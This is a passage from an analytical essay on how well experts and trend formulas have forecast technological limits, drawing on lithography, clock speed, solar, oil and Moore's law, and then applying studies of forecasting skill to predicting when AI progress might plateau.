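| Largest lens under the looser focus requirement | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 µm |
| Better resists and control, in production | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.38 µm |
| Better resists and control, in research | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 µm |

By 1994 industry experts put the limit at about 0.2 µm, close to the last figure in the table. The sixfold improvement in the table comes from bigger lenses, which account for a factor of three, and the lower k₁, which accounts for a factor of two. None of it comes from shorter wavelengths, which the experts had thought were the only practical way to make progress.

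No one doubted the Rayleigh formula, but every number the experts put into it described what the industry could do in the late 1970s or expected to be able to do soon. Henderson concludes that the experts mistook the current performance of components, and the current abilities of the people using them, for physical limits. After years of small improvements to one design, figures such as 0.167 had become so familiar that people no longer recognised them as assumptions.

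The new limit of 0.2 µm did not last either. In 1994, experts expected another method to replace optical lithography at the leading edge within three or four years. Resor describes a later industry plan in which light would print features down to 0.13 µm and then give way to X-rays, extreme ultraviolet, or beams of electrons or ions. The industry soon abandoned that plan too. SemiWiki traces the failure of X-ray lithography partly to the false assumption that light could never print features smaller than 0.25 µm.

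Chip makers later used light with a wavelength of 0.193 µm and filled the gap between lens and wafer with water, which raised the aperture to 1.35. According to Goossens, k₁ has fallen below 0.30 for the most critical layers of a chip. With these numbers, the Rayleigh formula gives a line of about 0.043 µm, one thirty-third of the limit experts calculated in the late 1970s. Manufacturers have printed even smaller features by splitting a pattern across several exposures. In a 2016 talk, *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, Nikon's Donis Flagello put the smallest features in mass production at a twentieth of the wavelength and called forecasting the technology's future "a fool's errand".

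The successor, extreme ultraviolet, also arrived late. Hogan reported in the early 2000s that the industry expected to use it in its most advanced machines by the end of that decade, but chip makers did not begin mass production with it until 2019. A forecaster who assumed in 1977 that printed lines would keep shrinking would have done better than the experts with their calculation.

### Clock speed and the opposite error

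Extending the trend in processor clock speed would have been a mistake. A processor works in step with an internal clock, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz, billions per second). Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, lists Intel processor speeds of 0.005 GHz in 1979 and 3.8 GHz in 2004, which works out to growth of about 30% a year.

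In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, who was in charge of processor architecture at Intel, forecast that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and carry out more than a trillion operations per second (*Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger, 2001). He had helped write a similar forecast in 1989, which gave the processor of 2000 a speed of just over 0.25 GHz. That forecast had been much too low, so he had good reason to worry about being too cautious again.

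The rest of the industry was also optimistic. Its 2001 joint technology plan, which Kahng (2002) reproduces, projected clock speeds of 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

In October 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz chip it had planned to release by the end of the year. *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips* (London, 2004) reported that heat had become difficult to manage, memory could not supply data fast enough, and electrical signals no longer had time to cross the chip within one clock tick. The Register (2004) still expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006.

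According to XDA Developers' *Intel breaks 6GHz barrier with new Core i9-13900KS*, the first 5 GHz processor went on sale in 2013. The lower end of Gelsinger's forecast was therefore more than four times too high. In 2024 Intel advertised a desktop processor with a top speed of 6.2 GHz, which implies growth of about 2.5% a year since 2004, slow enough to call a plateau.

Pollack, a colleague of Gelsinger's at Intel, had identified the main cause in 1999. In *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies*, he charted the power density of Intel's chips, the heat given off by each square centimetre. It had already passed that of a hot plate, and he warned that it would soon reach that of a nuclear reactor.

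The chart follows from a simple relation. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

C · V² · f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Each new generation of chips shrank the transistor's dimensions to about 0.7 of their former size, which also reduced C to 0.7. Suppose the voltage falls to 0.7 as well and the clock speed rises 1.4-fold. Power per transistor then falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 0.48. The transistor also takes up about 0.49 of its former area, so power density stays the same.

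Intel had not kept to this pattern. Pollack found that each generation cut the voltage only to about 0.8 of its previous value, while designers doubled the clock speed. Power per transistor therefore fell only to 0.7 × 0.8² × 2, or about 0.9, of its previous level, while the area per transistor halved. Power density rose by about 80% per generation as a result, a rate that would multiply it by ten in four generations. A slower rise in clock speed would have reduced the problem without removing it, because the voltage was still falling too slowly.

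In the paper that forecast 20 to 30 GHz, Gelsinger also warned that continuing the old trends would lead to "prohibitively large" power consumption. In the accompanying talk, Gelsinger doubted that anyone knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip and said that engineers would have to design around the problem, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001).

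One of Gelsinger's proposals was to put several processors on one chip. Pollack had observed that a more elaborate processor with twice the area gave only about 1.4 times the performance. Two simpler processors in the same area could give nearly twice the performance on work that could be split between them. Intel adopted this approach when it cancelled the 4 GHz chip, so multiple processors replaced higher clock speeds instead of helping to reach them. The forecast of a billion transistors by 2010, however, was correct.

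Calculations from physics seemed to rule out another decade of growth in both lithography and clock speed, but only the clock speed calculation held up. One difference is that lithographers could still improve their lenses, resists and focusing, while chip designers had little room to lower the voltage, because transistors that work at a lower voltage leak more current. This difference is much easier to see now than it was then. Gelsinger understood the obstacle well and still assumed engineers would overcome it, as they had earlier ones.

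### Solar forecasts that kept flattening

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a yearly outlook that includes projections of new solar power. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA's main scenario kept yearly installations at roughly their current level. When actual installations rose, the next outlook started from the higher figure and levelled off again. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* reports a comparison by Auke Hoekstra, an energy researcher in Eindhoven, in which the projections had been too low every year since 2002.

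According to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2015 outlook projected that yearly solar installations would stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the 2018 outlook projected a decline to 90 gigawatts (GW) a year by 2035. The IEA now estimates that 634 GW were installed in 2025, about seven times that amount. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) gives the IEA's earlier count of 605 GW, and SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) gives 664 GW.

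The scenarios described what would happen if governments kept their policies roughly as they were, so they were not quite forecasts, and some of the later growth came from stronger policies. But Koomey argues that installations should have kept growing even under constant policies, because the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25% with each doubling of total production. The world had about 500 GW of solar power at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would multiply that by five, which at that rate would cut the cost by 40 to 50%. The IEA's scenario therefore implied that much cheaper panels would attract hardly any extra buyers. Koomey suspects that the agency's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could absorb.

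Commercial forecasters, whose customers paid for accuracy, did only somewhat better. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, but the industry had passed that level by 2021. Extending the historical trend, on the other hand, produced an overestimate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its historical rate of 42.5% a year. With a year to go, solar is far short of that share, though the paper offered the calculation as an illustration of the trend, not as a firm forecast.

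Solar installations may now be levelling off. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expects them to fall by 14% in 2026, to 547 GW, which would be the first fall in more than a decade. The main cause is a Chinese rule change that forces solar producers to sell power on the open market at much lower prices. Forecasters misjudged this turn only months ahead. As late as August, the research firm BloombergNEF expected 649 GW for the year, and by the end of November it had cut its forecast to 556 GW.

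The IEA expects growth to resume in 2027 and annual installations to return to 632 GW in 2030. If so, installations will have been nearly flat for five years, at a level far above the one at which the old scenarios flattened. That would not vindicate those scenarios, since someone who predicts every year that growth is about to stop will eventually be right. Total solar capacity would also still be growing, because installations add to it. Even the reduced figure for 2026 would add about 18% to the roughly 3,000 GW already in place.

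### One method, two oil peaks

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast when oil production would peak. He assumed that yearly production would follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, and that the area under the curve would equal all the oil that producers could ever extract. If the curve is symmetrical, production peaks when producers have extracted half of this oil. Cumulative production then follows an S-curve, with its inflection point at the peak in yearly production and its ceiling at the total amount of recoverable oil.

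Hubbert used two estimates of recoverable oil in the United States. With 150 billion barrels, production would peak around 1965, and with 200 billion, around 1970. A third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years, for the same reason that a higher ceiling only slightly delays an inflection point. US production did peak in 1970, as the larger estimate had implied 14 years earlier, although Hubbert had considered that estimate optimistic. The date was accurate, but the actual peak of about 9.6 million barrels a day was about 17% higher than his curve.

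Hubbert assumed 1,250 billion barrels of recoverable oil worldwide and forecast that production would peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. Actual production in 2000 was about twice that and still rising. His estimate of recoverable oil was much too low, partly because producers kept finding large new fields and learned to extract more from old ones. He had correctly forecast the American peak with the same method in the same paper, so someone who judged the method by that success in 1975 would have had too much confidence in the world forecast.

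Hubbert's US forecast eventually failed too. In 2005 it would have seemed one of the best long-range forecasts ever made, because production had been declining for 35 years. US output fell to about 5 million barrels a day by 2008. Then producers began to extract large amounts of oil from shale, the same fracking boom for which Modis had to draw a separate curve. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day by 2024. Even a long decline does not prove that a technology or resource has peaked, since the amount of recoverable oil depends on prices and on methods that don't exist yet.

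### The receding end of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, so each predicted limit of optical lithography was also a threat to Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965, when the number was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years in the 1980s. Gelsinger's paper gives an average doubling time of 1.96 years for Intel's leading processors from the first to the Pentium 4.

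That is a good result for a forecast of a slowdown, although an average over three decades does not show when the slowdown came. Moore divided past growth into its causes, including larger chips, finer lines and cleverer layouts, rather than only fitting a curve to the total. He judged that designers had nearly exhausted the gains from layout, but that lines, which depended on lithography, could keep getting finer.

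Forecasts of the end of Moore's law have tended to place it a decade or two away. Gelsinger wrote in 2001 that economic and physical obstacles would not stop the law for at least ten years, or before chip features reached 0.03 µm. In 2005, Moore expected the industry to reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years. In October 2008, the lithography expert Chris Mack wrote in *Fab Future* that the law would continue for at least another eight to ten years, though in a different form.

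Not all of these forecasts were mistakes. Gelsinger and Mack gave a minimum, and a forecast that a trend will last at least ten years is still correct if it lasts twenty. But such a forecast doesn't estimate when the trend will end, so it is little help to someone who needs a date. Experts who repeat it every few years can seem to be postponing the end, even though they never predicted one.

Moore's forecast is harder to score because the result depends on what counts as the end of Moore's law. In 2023 Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, estimated that transistor counts were taking closer to three years to double. That corresponds to growth of about 26% a year, instead of the 41% implied by doubling every two years, which is a clear slowdown but far from a plateau. Some people in the industry say Moore's law is dead because the old pace has gone, while others say it is alive because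 transistor counts are still rising.

### Why stories of failure give no failure rate

These histories give forecasters three questions to ask about a claimed limit. The first, from Henderson's study, is which numbers in the calculation come from physical laws and which describe current equipment or skill. The second, from clock speed, is what exactly engineers would have to change to get around a known obstacle. The third, from oil, is whether a supposedly fixed quantity would grow if prices rose. The same questions apply to an estimate of AI's limits based on today's chips or training methods.

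The histories do not establish how often experts misjudge limits, because people are more likely to write about failed predictions. Henderson studied optical lithography because it lasted longer than expected. She points out that if X-ray lithography had replaced it on schedule, historians could have explained its end as a predictable result of the Rayleigh criterion. Few people would have found that worth studying. Hoekstra's chart also became famous because it showed predictions that had failed.

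If failed forecasts are retold more often than correct ones, experts will seem worse at predicting limits than they are. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts of technological limits and get 80 right. If half of the failures become well known but only one success in twenty does, readers will hear of ten failures and four successes, and will conclude that experts are wrong 71% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. These numbers are invented, but a forecaster who uses the well-known cases as a reference class can't correct for the bias without knowing how many successes are missing.

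The cases also don't show whether outsiders would have done better than experts. An outsider who extended the trend would have been more accurate than the lithography experts in 1977 and the IEA in 2015. With clock speed, the same approach would have failed badly, and Pollack, who identified the obstacle, was an expert at the company most committed to the trend. It is easy to pick the better approach in hindsight. To find out which is usually more accurate, researchers have to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out and score them all.

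## How technology forecasts of five to thirty years have scored

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond scored more than 6,000 forecasts of what technologies would cost. They had cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer. For nearly every year in each record, they ran a back-test, forecasting later costs from the data available at the time and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

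### How errors grow with lead time

Their method continues the recent trend. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, they assume that

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. The forecast takes the average change over the last m years and applies it to every year ahead.

New shocks push the cost away from the forecast. Over a lead time of τ years they add up to a variance of τK², where K is the typical size of one shock. The forecaster also misjudges μ a little, and because that mistake recurs every year, it adds τ²K²/m. The total variance of the error is

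K² · (τ + τ²/m).

In most of the tests m was 5, so at a lead time of five years the shocks and the misjudged starting rate of improvement contribute equally to the variance. At twenty years the misjudged rate contributes four times as much as the shocks. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is about three times as large at twenty years as at five.

Errors in the real data grew with lead time much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because an unusually good or bad year tended to be followed by another like it. Forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to the 16 years they tried in their main analysis.

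An error in the logarithm of cost multiplies or divides the forecast cost, so the ranges soon become very wide. The table shows forecast solar panel prices as a share of the price on the day of the forecast. They are calculated with the paper's full formula and its estimates for solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year.

| Lead time | Central forecast | 95% range | Chance that the price is no lower |
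|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 61% | 24 to 156% | 14% |
| 10 years | 37% | 9 to 158% | 8% |
| 20 years | 14% | 1.3 to 136% | 4% |
| 30 years | 5% | 0.2 to 110% | 3% |

A plateau could go unnoticed within ranges this wide. If the price fell on trend for ten years and then stopped falling for good, it would be at 37% of its starting level after thirty years, well inside the 95% range. The forecast would pass the test even though the trend had ended twenty years earlier. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so the ranges for something changing as fast as AI would probably be wider still.

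### Mostly milk at thirty years

Most cost records are too short to test a long forecast. When m is 5, the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list for their 53 technologies allow the following numbers of forecasts.

| Lead time | Technologies with a long enough record | Forecasts | Share about the cost of milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 48 | 477 | 14% |
| 10 years | 26 | 278 | 23% |
| 20 years | 9 | 121 | 45% |
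| 30 years | 5 | 59 | 75% |

Five technologies have a thirty-year test: American milk, transistors, computer memory, magnesium and aluminium. The milk record covers 79 years, about twice as many as any other. The 59 forecasts also overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 59 separate cases would. For example, a forecast from 1950 to 1980 covers nearly the same events as one from 1951 to 1981. Farmer and Lafond limited their main analysis to forecasts of up to twenty years, but found that including longer ones made little difference.

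Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast. Some of the trends may have been slowing, but the evidence is weak because there are so few long records.

The choice of technologies probably also makes trend extrapolation look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power and crude oil. They judged this from each technology's complete record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that improved for a few years and then stalled for decades could easily fail this test.

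None of these forecasts predicted that an improving technology would plateau, because the method always continues the recent rate. Other formulas have not done much better, including some that link cost to the total number of units produced so far instead of to time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) found the two approaches about equally accurate, and Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found only a slight advantage for using production. Both approaches still assume that improvement continues.

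### Flat stretches that ended

Performance may improve unevenly even when costs fall smoothly. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) studied the performance of 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 yearly observations. It proposed a model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays level, jumps, and then stays level again. The model estimates the waits and jumps from features such as a technology's age, the number of its rivals and the length of its earlier waits.

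Step And Wait's inventors compared its predictions with those of eight other models, both for years held back from the data and for entire technologies. It did better than traditional S-curves such as the Bass and Gompertz models. An independent test would be stronger evidence, but the result counts against the idea that performance usually follows one smooth S-curve.

In Sood and Tellis's data, technologies that had waited a long time between improvements tended to keep making large ones, so a long flat stretch was poor evidence that a technology had finished improving. They give the example of gas-discharge lamps, which stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps before a large improvement put them ahead again. At the start of that period, it would have been correct to forecast a ten-year plateau but not a permanent one.

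Step And Wait comes closer than the other formulas to predicting a plateau, because it includes flat stretches and estimates their length. But it assumes that another step follows each flat stretch, so it cannot predict when the steps will end. Some flat stretches may also reflect business decisions, because companies sometimes hold back a better product until launching it is profitable.

### Experts against trend formulas

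Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts of energy technology costs with those of four trend formulas in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The experts had given low, middle and high estimates of future costs in earlier years. Meng and colleagues checked such estimates for six technologies against actual costs in 2019, and calculated what the formulas would have predicted from the data available in the same period as the estimates.

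A forecaster's 5th-to-95th percentile range should contain the actual cost nine times out of ten. The formulas' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from a research centre involved in the study, the formulas' middle estimates were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. In the forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the formulas', which suggests that overconfidence is part of the reason the experts' ranges missed more often.

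The forecasts covered ten years at most, and the six technologies were related. Policies that supported clean energy could have lowered several of the costs at once, so the study offers fewer independent tests than it seems to. The researchers warn against concluding that formulas generally beat experts.

Both methods were too pessimistic. In five of the six cases, costs in 2019 were lower than the middle forecasts. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power costs also fell far more in five years than experts had expected in 2015. Yet Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, so a forecaster can't correct expert estimates by always assuming faster progress.

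Experts may do better when they assess a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its progress directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The outcomes were already known when the method was tested, and wide ranges would make a high overlap easier to achieve.

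Meng and colleagues asked how low costs would be by a given year. An expert who expected a plateau could have given a figure close to the current cost, but the researchers did not score such answers separately.

### Political forecasts after twenty-five years

The best long-range test of human forecasters concerns world politics. In the 1980s and 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists for the project behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most of the forecasts were for one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat either well-informed people from other fields or simple extrapolation of past frequencies. Forecasts further into the future were less accurate.

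Tetlock had also collected some longer-range forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also estimated the chance that borders would change or regions secede in 40 cases.

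Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(f − x)²,

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table compares average scores with those of a rule that always gives change a probability of zero.

| Topic | Lead time | Always "no change" | Generalists | Specialists |
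|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than generalists at every lead time. When a country declared itself a nuclear power within 25 years, specialists had on average given this a 72% chance and generalists 52%. Specialists also gave lower probabilities than generalists to countries that never declared, so they were not simply predicting more declarations. On borders, specialists were no more accurate than generalists, and errors grew with lead time about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

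The nuclear result shows that some people can forecast some events 25 years ahead, which sceptics had doubted. But it depends on very few events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers. Forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which change is slow and rare.

When change is rare, a low Brier score doesn't necessarily show skill at timing it. Suppose a forecaster says every year for twenty years that there is no chance AI progress will plateau in the next 12 months, and a plateau begins in the last of those years. The forecaster's average score would be 0.05, the same as the specialists' 25-year score on nuclear weapons, even though the forecaster failed to predict the plateau.

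Scores based on a single run of history can also favor the wrong forecasters. The proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, against 13% for the others, and scored better because no war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a war, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Until an unlikely break in a trend happens, such as a plateau in AI progress, experts who dismiss it will look more accurate than those who don't.

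The study also checked whether answers for different lead times fitted together. If an event has the same probability f in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

At this constant risk, someone who gives a 20% chance of a plateau within five years should give 36% for ten years, 59% for twenty and 74% for thirty. People whose five-year probability was 10% or more mostly raised it too little for the longer periods. The formula is only a rough guide for AI, because the risk may well change over time. Still, a forecaster who gives nearly the same probability for five years and for thirty needs a reason.

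Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at the longest lead time, 25 years. At that range, the mean was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, probably because many individual errors were random and cancelled out. But averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares.

### Grading old lists of coming technologies

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In Richard Albright's 2002 assessment of the list, more than 40% of the predictions counted as successful, according to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017). That is a poor result for events that the forecasters called very likely.

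About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Computing already had a strong trend in 1967, and it continued for the next three decades. Their success there is evidence that a trend can support a forecast for that long, but their weaker record in other fields is a reason not to expect this of every technology.

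Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) rated military forecasts more favourably. They found that forecasts from the 1990s about technologies that would appear by 2020 were quite accurate overall, at lead times of 20 to 30 years. Like Kahn and Wiener's list, these were mainly predictions of what would arrive, so they are little evidence of whether anyone can foresee when improvement will stop.

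Funk graded a less successful set of forecasts. From 2001 to 2005, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* published four lists of ten technologies that it expected to have a profound impact soon. Funk looked up their sales, mostly for 2015. Seven of the 40 descriptions were too broad to match to any market. Of the other 33, only four had sales above $10 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million. The lists left out smartphones, cloud computing and tablets, among others.

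Sales are a crude measure of impact, and the result depends on when they are measured. Funk put sales for natural language processing, one of the picks from 2001, at between $1 billion and $5 billion. That field produced today's chatbots, so the pick would score much higher in 2026.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed long-range forecasting exercises for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. His main conclusion was that it is difficult to learn much from those exercises.

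Many predictions are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which a grader could call right or wrong depending on whether a chess computer counts. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody kept the necessary records. In 1980, forecasters predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.

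Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so a grader cannot check their calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If half of someone's predictions come true, that person is well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%.

A high success rate may mean that the questions were easy. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, less than 3% above the actual figure of about 370. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overestimated the increase by roughly a quarter. A fair test would compare the forecast with a simple alternative, such as continuing the earlier trend, but Muehlhauser found that old forecasting exercises seldom allow this.

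Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study by Carie Mullins, which graded long-range forecasts from documents of the 1960s to 1980s. Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from for many of the same reasons, and was not convinced by its random-guessing baseline. He also reports in the review that experts' accuracy in Tetlock's earlier work declined towards chance over five years, but by less than he had expected from the common misreading that experts do no better than chance that far ahead.

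### No track record for plateaus

None of these studies separately scores forecasts that a technology would stop improving, at any horizon, including twenty and thirty years. Examples such as Hubbert's oil forecasts exist, but everyone who collected them already knew how they had turned out.

There is far more scored evidence on other questions at five and ten years than at twenty or thirty, and this shorter-range evidence generally supports extending a trend with a wide margin of error. At about twenty years, the evidence is mainly cost forecasts for nine technologies, Tetlock's 82 questions at 25 years, and Kott and Perconti's military predictions. At about thirty years, it is five cost records, Kahn and Wiener's list, and the longest-range military predictions.

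Researchers could test plateau forecasts on existing cost records. At each date, they would use a method to estimate the probability that an improving technology would stop improving for the next ten years, then compare those probabilities with how often this happened. They would have to put back the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond removed, because the test needs cases in which improvement stopped.

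## When expert judgement can be trusted, and why plateau forecasts are a hard case

Nobody has scored enough plateau forecasts to show who is good at making them, but psychologists have studied which kinds of task people become good at. Gary Klein admired the intuition of firefighters and other professionals, which he had studied for much of his career, whereas Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition failed. After several years of trying to settle their differences, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed about most things.

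### Two conditions for skill

They describe expert intuition as recognition. Something in a situation reminds the expert of a pattern in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests did, and researchers who interviewed them identified cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public sign that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

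An expert's confidence is a poor reason to trust their judgement when these conditions are not met. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about them.

The same person can also be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but bad at judging whether its shares are cheap. Professionals often get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones, so success with the first can make them overconfident about the second. AI researchers who correctly predict how the next model will perform may be overconfident in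 the same way when they forecast AI capabilities in 2046.

Kahneman and Klein went further and classed long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity" environment, in which outcomes are effectively unpredictable. That was too strong, because Tetlock's specialists on nuclear proliferation later proved clearly more accurate than generalists, even when forecasting 25 years ahead. A lack of quick feedback is a good reason to doubt forecasters' skill, but it does not prove that they have none.

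### Ten features of a task

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992), one of the studies behind that consensus, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different fields. Researchers found poor judgement in clinical psychologists and good judgement in physicists.

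Shanteau's review found real expertise among professionals such as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among others, including stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for instance, are better at checking unpaid bills than at spotting signs of fraud.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) summarises this research as ten features of tasks at which experts do well. The table applies each feature to forecasting when AI capability growth will level off.

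| Experts do well when | Does this hold for an AI plateau? |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | No. Training methods and tests keep changing |
| They judge things, not behaviour | Partly. Chips are things, but spending depends on investors and governments |
| They agree on what they are looking at | No. They disagree about which measure of capability matters |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Partly. Growth over the next year is easier to predict than its end |
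| People expect some errors | Yes |
| The task repeats | No. Nobody has yet watched AI capability level off for good |
| They get feedback | No. It takes years to confirm a plateau |
| Objective analysis is possible | Partly. Researchers can measure past growth but cannot fully explain it |
| The problem splits into parts | Partly. Chips, electricity and money can be studied separately, but future inventions cannot |
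| Decision aids are common | Partly. Trend models exist, but they have no track record on plateaus |

Armstrong and Sotala consider feedback one of the most important features of a task when judging whether to trust experts, and feedback on plateau forecasts is especially poor. If a forecaster predicts in 2026 that AI will level off in 2036, nobody can confirm it until about 2039.

The feedback could also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches that patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease. Forecasts of technological limits can also help cause what they predict. Henderson cites research on disk drives in which companies that expected a technology to reach its limit moved their resources to competing technologies. If investors believed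 a forecast that AI was about to level off and stopped paying for data centres, the forecast might come true even if its reasoning was bad.

When cues are weak, simple statistical rules often do better than people. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, people were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. However, a rule needs roughly stable conditions and a body of similar cases. Plateau forecasts lack both, so a formula isn't automatically a better guide than an expert.

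### A famous comparison that went wrong

Armstrong and Sotala used the ten features to judge predictions of when AI would match human abilities, and expected those predictions to be poor. They then looked at a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Those dates were often fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala sorted 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 34% of the experts' predictions and 39% of the non-experts'. They concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of amateurs.

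This conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts because they had given reasons for some of their predictions and not for others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

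Armstrong also sorted the predictions by the forecaster's background. In the table, AGI researchers are people who work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

| Group | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

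The groups differ, although each contains few predictions, but the difference doesn't show which group knew more. People who think general AI is achievable soon are more likely to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise. MIRI, the research institute where Sotala worked, also notes that the database probably contains too many early dates, because people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish predictions.

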